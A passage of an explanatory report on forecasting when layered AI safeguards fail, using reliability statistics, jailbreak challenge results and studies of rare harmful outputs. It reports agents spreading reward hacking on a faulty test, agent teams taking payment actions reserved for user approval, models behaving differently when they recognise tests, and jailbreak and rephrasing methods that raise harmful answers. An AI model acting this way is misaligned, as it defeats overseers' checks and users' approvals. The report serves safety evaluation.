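To estimate roughly what such an overlap would mean for a forecast, suppose two copies back each other up and 90% of first failures take out both. Under the common-shock formula, the shared shock then accounts for about 95% of each copy's hazard. Adding the second copy would extend mean life by 5% over a single copy, compared with 50% if the copies failed independently. The 5% is only an illustration, because the overlap was observed in failures on single tasks rather than in failure times, but it suggests how little a second copy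 may add.

The same data confirm that dependence helps a system whose components must all work. Both copies succeeded on 60% of the tasks, compared with the 38% expected if they had failed independently.

Much of the dependence seems to come from hard tasks. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of a model on interpreting a teammate's behaviour in the cooperative card game Hanabi. With GPT-5.4-mini, all three copies were wrong together 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With several Claude models, the figure was 4.7 to 18.6 times. A statistical model based only on how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each AI model was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

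If difficulty explains the overlap, a developer can reduce it by forecasting easy and hard work separately. Separate forecasts won't remove mistakes that models share for other reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

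Models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who replaces each safeguard with a stronger model may therefore make the safeguards better but less independent.

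A useful summary is the number of independent components that a correlated group is worth. For k components with an average correlation of r between their errors, it is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, so together they are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Twenty judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.4, and adding more would never bring the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), though fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

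### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

The important number for the chatbot is how often all three safeguards fail together, and correlations between pairs don't determine it. Suppose each of three filters misses half of all attacks, and each pair misses a quarter of them together, as they would if they were independent. These figures are consistent with all three filters missing the same quarter of attacks, but also with no attack getting past all three.

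Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that copulas fitted to pairs of language models underestimated how often all the models failed together. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, the most widely used kind, to the correlation between every pair of models, and it predicted a rate of 2.3%. A Clayton copula fitted to the average pair predicted 2.6%. The shortfall grew with the number of models, from none for pairs, as expected, to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67 under a simpler Gaussian copula.

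Chen attributes the gap to a common shock, here a set of problems that every model fails. There were only 17 such problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a grading error would also look like a problem that no model can solve. Still, the result recurred on programming tasks, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

Question format had a large effect. On graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions. Guessing probably explains much of this difference, since with enough models at least one will guess correctly. Safeguards are more like the written test, so a developer who uses a multiple-choice benchmark to measure dependence between failures is likely to underestimate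 it.

Collecting more data doesn't fix a copula of the wrong kind. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a Gaussian copula exactly. All three succeeded together 33% of the time, whereas the copula implies 39%. They fitted the copula and calculated a lower bound on joint success that should have held 95% of the time. It held in 36% of simulations with 250 observations and 1% with 2,000, because the extra data moved the bound closer to the incorrect 39%. When the components followed the Gaussian copula, the bound held about 95% of the time at every sample size.

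One alternative is to assume nothing about dependence, but the resulting bounds are often useless. If four components each work 75% of the time, the chance that all four work could be as low as zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead calculate the worst case consistent with the joint successes they measured. Four copies of one model all succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. The guaranteed minimum was only 25% based on the success rates of single copies and pairs, and rose to 41% when the rates for triples were added.

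A developer with three safeguards can skip the copula and count how often a test attack gets past all three. This gives a rate per request rather than a failure time. Fitting a copula to failure times would require separate records for each safeguard, which testers rarely keep.

### When one failure strains the rest

Components can also become dependent because they divide up work. When an input filter breaks, the trained refusal receives the requests that the filter used to stop. If the filter had been blocking 90% of harmful requests, the safeguards behind it now receive ten times as many. Their hazards per hour could rise tenfold, even though neither is any weaker against a single request. For the chatbot with a break at hour 20, a tenfold rise would move the median time of serious failure from hour 143 to hour 32.

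Buono and Navarro (2024), in *Simulations and predictions of future values in the time-homogeneous load-sharing model*, give a method for predicting failures when one component's failure can change the hazards of the others. Each component's hazard is constant between failures. After a failure, the new hazards may depend on which components have failed and in what order. If the latest failure happened at time t and the hazards of the surviving components add up to M, the next failure has a median time of t + (ln 2)/M and a 90% interval from t + 0.051/M to t + 3.00/M.

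In a milder version of the chatbot example, attackers divide a fixed effort equally among whatever safeguards remain. Each hazard starts at 0.01 per hour, rises to 0.015 when two are left and to 0.03 for the last one. The total is always 0.03, so every gap between failures averages 33 hours. After a break at hour 20:

| Event | Median, no load sharing | 90% interval | Median, load sharing | 90% interval |
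|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second safeguard breaks | Hour 55 | 23 to 170 | Hour 43 | 22 to 120 |
| Serious failure | Hour 143 | 45 to 388 | Hour 76 | 32 to 178 |

Estimating the hazards is harder than using them. With three different safeguards, the model needs three hazards before any failure, six after the first and six more after the second, because a safeguard's hazard can depend on which others have failed and in what order. A single attack on one service provides at most three waiting times, one for each failure. Developers would probably have to measure directly how one failure affects the other safeguards, by switching one off in a test system and timing how long the others last.

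### Failures that spread

AI agents that read one another's work can pass on bad behaviour as well as extra strain. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did.

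Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. A forecaster who measured the 2% rate and assumed independence would have expected about four cheats in that last round, but the networks averaged about 57.

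Smaller experiments that changed only what an agent saw support copying, rather than some other cause, as the reason neighbours behave alike. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A log that includes only failures that got past review would therefore leave out events that make other agents more likely to fail. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, keeping cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds.

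The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A load-sharing model that kept every hazard raised after the first failure would have badly overpredicted cheating on that problem, so a forecaster needs evidence on how long the effect lasts as well as how large it is.

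Agents can also pass on failures by leaving out part of their instructions. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on office tasks where some actions, such as issuing a payment, were reserved for the user's later approval. Teams with one level of supervisors took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels did so in 19.8%. A single agent with the same tools did so in at most 1%. If a supervisor leaves out the restriction when delegating a task, every agent below that supervisor works without it. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase came from depth itself.

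Extra variance in failure counts can be a sign of such clustering. Pan and colleagues compared the monthly number of times that self-driving cars left autonomous mode with the number expected if these events were independent and their rate per mile changed smoothly. The variance was about twice as large as expected for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to expected for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variance, the researchers could no longer distinguish that fall from no change. Changes in routes or in the fleet would also produce extra variance. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which a history of earlier incidents improved the prediction of later ones in two sets of AI agent logs.

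The gaps between failures give a limited check here too, when each gap is multiplied by the number of copies running. Hidden differences between copies make this product rise over successive failures, while failures that spread or add to the load on the remaining copies tend to make it fall. In the load-sharing example, the products would average 100, 67 and 33 hours. The products for the hospitals show no sign of spreading failures, but three gaps are weak evidence, and the two effects could cancel out.

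A better test is to replay the input that triggered a failure. Suppose the third hospital incident came from an unusual drug name. The developer can enter the same name, in a test setting, into the 17 copies still running. If they all give a safe answer, the failure probably had a local cause. If they all recommend the dangerous dose, each copy will fail when someone at its hospital asks about the drug, so the date of the next incident depends mainly on how often doctors prescribe it.

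## Forecasting before anything has failed

Every forecast so far started from at least one failure, but early records often contain none. Suppose the 20 hospitals reach day 40 without an incident. Their copies of the assistant have run for a total of 800 days. The usual estimate of the mean lifetime would divide those 800 days by zero failures, and there is no first failure from which to predict a second. The developer can still work out which failure rates are unlikely given the clean record, but would learn more by measuring how close the assistant came to failing.

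### What a clean record supports

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 queries, drawn independently from the queries real users will send, and get no harmful answers. If each query has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is 0.003 and lower for larger p, so 3 in 1,000 is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For other records with no failures, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because −ln(0.05) is 3.0. The same reasoning gives the hospitals a 95% lower bound of 800/3.0, or 267 days, on the mean lifetime of a copy.

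To turn the bound into a forecast, we need a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that j more trials are clean after k clean ones is (k + 1)/(k + j + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that another 1,000 are clean is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1.

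| Further queries | Chance that all are clean, uniform prior | Chance that all are clean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 30% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

The forecasts for a million queries differ by a factor of 30 only because their priors differ. A developer with good reason to think that p was one in 10 million could still think so after 1,000 clean trials, and would then give a million queries a 90% chance of passing without failure. With no other evidence, it would take about 58 million clean trials to show with 95% confidence that a million queries have a 95% chance of passing without failure.

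Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but only in proportion to their size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI audited about 700,000 real ChatGPT responses after releasing GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Dividing 3 by 700,000 gives an upper bound of one response in 233,000. They set their own threshold at one in 35,000 because they assumed that an audit reliably notices a behaviour only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

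The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real traffic. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 1,000 clean trials may be weak evidence about even the next 1,000 real queries. OpenAI's alternative is to take real conversations with an older model and have the new one write the next response. The share of these that looked like tests was close to the share in real traffic.

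### Measuring near misses

A refusal looks the same in the record whether the model would refuse that query every time or give a harmful answer once in 200 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that testers have not yet seen by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values in a much larger deployment.

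The method has four steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000, −1.53 for one in 100 and 0.37 for one half. It spreads out very small probabilities, and no score ever corresponds to a probability above 1.

2. Rank the m test queries by score. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).

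3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score for the ten highest queries, and fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer.

4. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n and solve, which gives −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.) Then convert the score back to a probability.

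The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. For many common distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot. The theory also allows two other limiting shapes, so forecasters have to check against data whether the line is straight for a given model and behaviour.

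An invented example shows how fast the forecasts can rise. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability p of one in 10,000, the tenth most dangerous has one in a million, and the other eight in the top ten lie on the line between those two. A query ten times as rare then scores 0.405 higher, which multiplies −log p by two thirds.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability |
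|---|---|
| One in 1,000 (highest in the test) | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| One in 1 million | 6.5% |
| One in 10 million | 16% |

Testers who took one answer per query would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the line predicts that a million queries will include one that causes a failure in about 1 of every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

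Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to generate 100,000 queries for each substance. They then calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

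The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so its forecasts depend mostly on typical queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
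| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which is an advantage because underestimates are the more dangerous error. But their average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer with only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of these.

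The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted answers that contained a key term. The method's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When no test query produced the term more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. These errors are smaller partly because the probabilities started much higher and can't exceed 1.

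In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same generator, nobody adapted their attacks to the model's answers, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A public chatbot would be a much harder case in all three respects.

### Tests on other models

The target models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on dangerous substances with newer models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, come closest to a replication. They avoided hazardous material because repeating the experiment would have meant releasing content that could be misused. In one test, they took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word.

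They tried eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as in Jones and colleagues' smallest test. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, forecasts for the smallest Qwen3 model and for logged replies were mostly too high. The method therefore has no consistent bias that a developer could subtract.

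Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three main causes. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast too high on average when the true tail is straight. The second is curvature, since a straight line fitted to a curved tail drifts away from it as the forecast reaches further. The third is a rare kind of query that the test happened to miss, which makes the forecast too low.

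For serious failures, the most worrying queries are the kinds missing from the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an attack that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such an attack, while a deployment of a million queries will almost certainly include several. No curve fitted to the other queries can reveal the attack. Testers can look for such attacks deliberately, but then the test is no longer a random sample, and they need a separate estimate of how often real users would try them.

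Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a different method to newer commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that gave the longest answers and generates variations on them for the next stage. If each stage keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, reaching a given length after three stages implies a probability of about one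 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's answers, but its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (April 2026) reduce the sampling required by a factor of 10 to 20 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

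A model's most likely answer to a request can be harmless even when repeated sampling would produce a harmful one. In one test, five open models received 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

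The less compute-intensive method is importance sampling. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all answers estimates the original model's elicitation probability. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the weights of those harmful answers average 1/5,000, the estimate is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples.

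These estimates depend heavily on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous wording. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could badly underestimate the risk from users who word it differently.

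Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than it sounds, because a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both groups. They didn't extrapolate to a much larger deployment. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Its accuracy also depends on the AI judge that labels answers as harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 paper, proposes another way to measure rare events and suggests using its results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

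### From a risk to the time of the first failure

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for a fixed number of queries. The same calculation, repeated for every n, gives a distribution for the time of the first failure. If the i-th query has elicitation probability p_i and the chatbot answers it once, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

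This is also the chance that the first failure comes by query n. The developer doesn't know in advance which queries users will send. If they are independent draws from one distribution, averaging over them gives 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average elicitation probability of all possible queries. The wait is therefore close to exponential with mean 1/p̄, and the hazard per query is constant even though some queries are far more dangerous than others. (It would fall if attackers kept repeating one fixed set of prompts, as in the attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed.)

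In the invented example, averaging over the fitted line gives a p̄ of about 1.3 in a million. The median time of the first harmful answer is then about 520,000 queries, and the 90% interval runs from 39,000 to 2.3 million. The developer can convert these figures to dates using a forecast of daily use.

The predicted time depends on how failure is defined. Suppose the serious failure is the first query that draws a harmful answer at least one time in ten, which an attacker could reuse. According to the same line, one query in 2.6 million does this, so the median wait is 1.8 million queries. The first harmful answer will probably come earlier, from a query that usually doesn't produce one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk can be high when no single query reliably produces harmful answers.

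The interval from 39,000 to 2.3 million is calculated as if the fitted line were exact, like the plug-in intervals for the hospitals. About 92% of p̄ in the example comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 queries would usually contain few or none of these. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20, for the chance of at least one harmful answer. An error of that size in p̄ would put the median anywhere from 26,000 to 10 million queries. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to later work, so the developer has no tested way to widen the interval.

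Even a wider interval would not account for several risks. The first failure could come much earlier if the forecast omits a kind of attack, or if attackers learn from one another, because their queries are then not independent draws. Harmful answers that the judge misses would also make the true wait shorter than the forecast, as with the bounds on toxic text.

### Choosing between the methods

Predictions from order statistics need observed failures, but the developer can use them without knowing why anything failed or having access to the model. They suit the chatbot whose testers have permanently broken one safeguard, and the hospitals after their third incident.

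Tail extrapolation can start from a record with no failures, but it needs a measure of how close each query came to failure. Getting that measure from 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 test queries means judging 10 million answers. Importance sampling reduces this to 500 answers per query, or 500,000 in total. The conformal lower bounds described earlier also use repeated sampling, but they apply to individual prompts and don't extrapolate to rarer ones.

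Some safeguards don't produce useful elicitation probabilities. An input filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text has a probability of 0 or 1 of letting it through, so testing it again adds no information. Forecasters might be able to extrapolate from the filter's danger score instead, since Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same extrapolation to a measure of how badly a simulated agent performed in a maze of traps. Nobody appears to have tested this on the filters that companies use.

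The test queries must also resemble real ones, which favours companies with access to their own traffic. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5 models would misbehave, their estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 using public ones from 2023 and 2024. Most of the behaviours they studied were common enough to count directly. A mismatch could matter much more for rare failures, where a few unusual queries account for most of the risk.

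A developer can use both methods in turn. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as queries arrive. The first real failure then checks the forecast. In the invented example, the forecast gives only a 4% chance of a harmful answer within the first 30,000 queries. If one appears that early, the developer should suspect that the test missed a kind of query, and find out what was unusual about that query before refitting the line.

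## Whether early records carry over to a deployment that keeps changing

Every forecast so far assumes that a system stays as it was when it was tested or observed, but AI companies usually change their systems before long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, citing national security concerns about its hacking abilities, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the model returned on 1 July, after a fix for the jailbreak that had led to the order. An analyst who counted calendar days from release to relaunch would record 22 days of service, but the public had used the model for only about three, and any failures in those days happened before the fix.

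Changes like these can make the predicted date of a serious failure too early or too late. Testers usually attack a system harder than its users do, so records from testing make a serious failure look nearer than it is. Ignoring a repair that works has the same effect. If attackers learn from their failed attempts, the failure comes sooner than predicted.

### From hours of testing to time in use

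Manufacturers who can't wait years for a part to fail test it under more stress than it will meet in use. They then multiply the test time by an acceleration factor. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, define the factor as

A = (life under normal conditions)/(life under stress).

If a part fails after t hours under stress, it would have failed after A × t hours in normal use. The share of parts that fail within t hours of normal use therefore equals the share that failed within t/A hours in the test, and every quantile of the failure time is A times as long in normal use as in the test.

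The standard example of accelerated testing uses heat. In the Arrhenius model, the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an activation energy that depends on the material. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the rate at the test temperature to the rate at the normal operating temperature. For a chip with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, tested at 125°C and used at 55°C, the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to nearly nine years of use. Engineers can estimate E by testing at several temperatures.

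In the earlier chatbot example, an hour of attack was equivalent to 20 days of ordinary use, an acceleration factor of 480. The factor would be 48 if ordinary users tried comparable attacks ten times as often.

Pan and colleagues list three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system. Testers can run it more often, feed it harder inputs, or put it in a harsher environment, such as one where its tools keep failing. Testers can directly calculate the acceleration factor only for the first. Sending ordinary queries ten times as fast gives a factor of ten if the queries are independent draws from normal traffic. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, mainly changes the inputs, and no accepted equation relates an attacker's skill to a safeguard's hazard rate the way the Arrhenius equation relates temperature to the rate of a reaction.

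Developers seldom know the factor because calculating it requires the system's life in normal use, which is what they are trying to forecast. They could use the factor from an older version. If that version broke after 30 hours of testing and 6,000 hours of use, its factor was 200, and a new version that lasts 100 hours of testing might last 20,000 in use. But this assumes that testers and users have changed by the same amount since then, and a ratio based on one failure in testing and one in use is very rough.

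Stress testing can also cause failures that would hardly ever happen in use, and then no factor can convert the time to failure in testing into the time to failure in use. OpenAI gave testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. An attack found with this help may be nearly impossible to find without it. A developer could vary access as engineers vary temperature, by timing how long separate teams with full, partial and no inside information take to find an attack, and extrapolating from the results. Each team would need new testers, because people can't forget what they have learned about a safeguard.

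### How long safeguards have lasted under attack

Several organisations have published the time, or at least the effort, spent looking for universal jailbreaks, the reusable kind of bypass that most resembles a permanent component failure. Anthropic ran two tests of its classifiers, one by invitation and one open to the public in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in dollars and covers four models.

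| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in a week | Four people got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak |
| AISI, earlier system | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI, later system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
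| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | About $14,000 each | No universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 each | Both broken |

The public challenge comes closest to the conditions the theory needs, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%.

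A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would have done badly here. With effort spread evenly over the week, the first five days gave about 2,640 hours without a success. The rule from the previous section then gives a 95% upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Even at that rate, the chance of four or more successes in the last two days was only 3%.

The hazard probably rose for several reasons. Participants had to get through eight questions, so nobody could finish immediately, and they presumably learned as they went. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have drawn more effort later in the week. Whatever the causes, the measured rise supports the earlier suspicion that an exponential distribution overestimates how long safeguards last under sustained attack.

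All 339 participants got past the first question, six got past the seventh, and four got past the eighth. With the time at which each person passed each level, these data would suit the order-statistic method. A forecaster could use the times at which someone passed the first two or three levels to predict when they will pass the eighth, then check the prediction intervals against the people who got furthest. Most participants would count as censored.

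AISI's two times to a universal jailbreak differ by a factor of about 42, but each is a single measurement. If such times are exponentially distributed, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio of the means runs from about 2 to 800. The later system was very likely harder to break, but two measurements are too few to tell how much harder.

The two times also measured different things. In the first test, the expert spent ten minutes finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the second test required a new one. The ten minutes don't include the unknown amount of time someone originally spent discovering the public vulnerability. Publication can therefore cut the next attacker's time from hours to minutes, even if the system doesn't change. A forecast based on how long the first discovery took stops applying once the method spreads.

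FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a censored observation, since testing found no universal jailbreak below that estimated cost. For attacks that software can run by itself, it is sensible to measure the time to failure in money spent, but a forecaster still has to guess how much real attackers will spend.

None of these times carries over easily to another system. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). The times also depend heavily on the kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at AISI, also describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, so a record from last year reflects the skills attackers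 had then.

Real use can even be harsher than testing. If 10,000 people who want to break a chatbot each spend an hour a week on it, they match the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's challenge in less than three days. The acceleration factor, measured in calendar time, is then below one. But Anthropic's participants had an advantage, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions.

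### What a repair does to the forecast

The theorem for coherent systems assumes that broken components stay broken. Suppose instead that the chatbot's developers repair each broken safeguard in an average of ten hours, and that a repaired safeguard is as good as new. Each safeguard still has a mean lifetime of 100 hours, and a serious failure still requires all three to be broken at the same time.

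After the first safeguard breaks, the serious failure comes an average of 150 hours later without repairs and 4,650 hours later with them. Repairs make the wait 31 times as long because the developers usually restore the first safeguard before a second one breaks. A forecast that ignores repairs would therefore place the failure far too early.

Repairs are rarely that good. A developer who blocks one phrasing removes one way past the filter and leaves the others. Reliability engineers distinguish a repair that makes a unit as good as new from a minimal repair, which gets it working again but leaves it as likely to fail as it was just before it broke. Blocking one phrasing is usually much closer to a minimal repair.

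Reliability-growth models describe what happens when people keep finding and fixing faults. In the simplest version of the model that Zheng and colleagues present, a system starts with ω faults, and each remaining one has a probability h of coming to light in a given week. Developers fix each fault as soon as it appears. The expected number found by week t is

m(t) = ω × (1 − (1 − h)^t).

If a filter has 20 possible bypasses and h is 10%, testers should find two in the first week and about 14 in the first 12 weeks. They should find only 0.6 in week 13.

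The full model lets effort and other conditions change h. Doubling the effort replaces 1 − h with (1 − h)², which raises the weekly chance of finding each bypass from 10% to 19%. The expected number of bypasses found in week 13 would then be 1.1 instead of 0.6. A manager who saw only the counts might think the filter had become worse, when the developers had hired more testers.

Faddi and colleagues used an image classifier to produce data of this kind, which Zheng and colleagues include in their public repository. They trained the classifier on 50,000 images and attacked it with altered versions of 10,000 others. Then they retrained it on a mixture that included the altered images, and repeated the cycle up to 30 times. Pan and colleagues point out that accuracy sometimes fell before recovering, so retraining didn't improve the classifier steadily. The experiment shows that growth models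 can be fitted to data from an AI system under attack, but a small image classifier is very different from a chatbot with several safeguards.

The model's weakest assumption for chatbots is that the number of faults is fixed. Attackers invent new methods, and each update to the underlying model may create bypasses that didn't exist before. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak of GPT-5.6, works on a fix and tests again. Passing the second test is good evidence that that jailbreak no longer works, but to estimate how many others remain, the developers would need to know how many new ones turn up per hour of searching.

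### The California vehicle records

Self-driving cars provide the best public example of fitting such models to an AI system in real use. The 479 disengagements from California, in which cars left autonomous mode, come with mileage for each car and month. Hong and colleagues treat them as recurrent events, meaning that a car can have one, carry on, and have another. They use a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that can change over time. For car i, the rate on day t is

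λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) × x_i(t),

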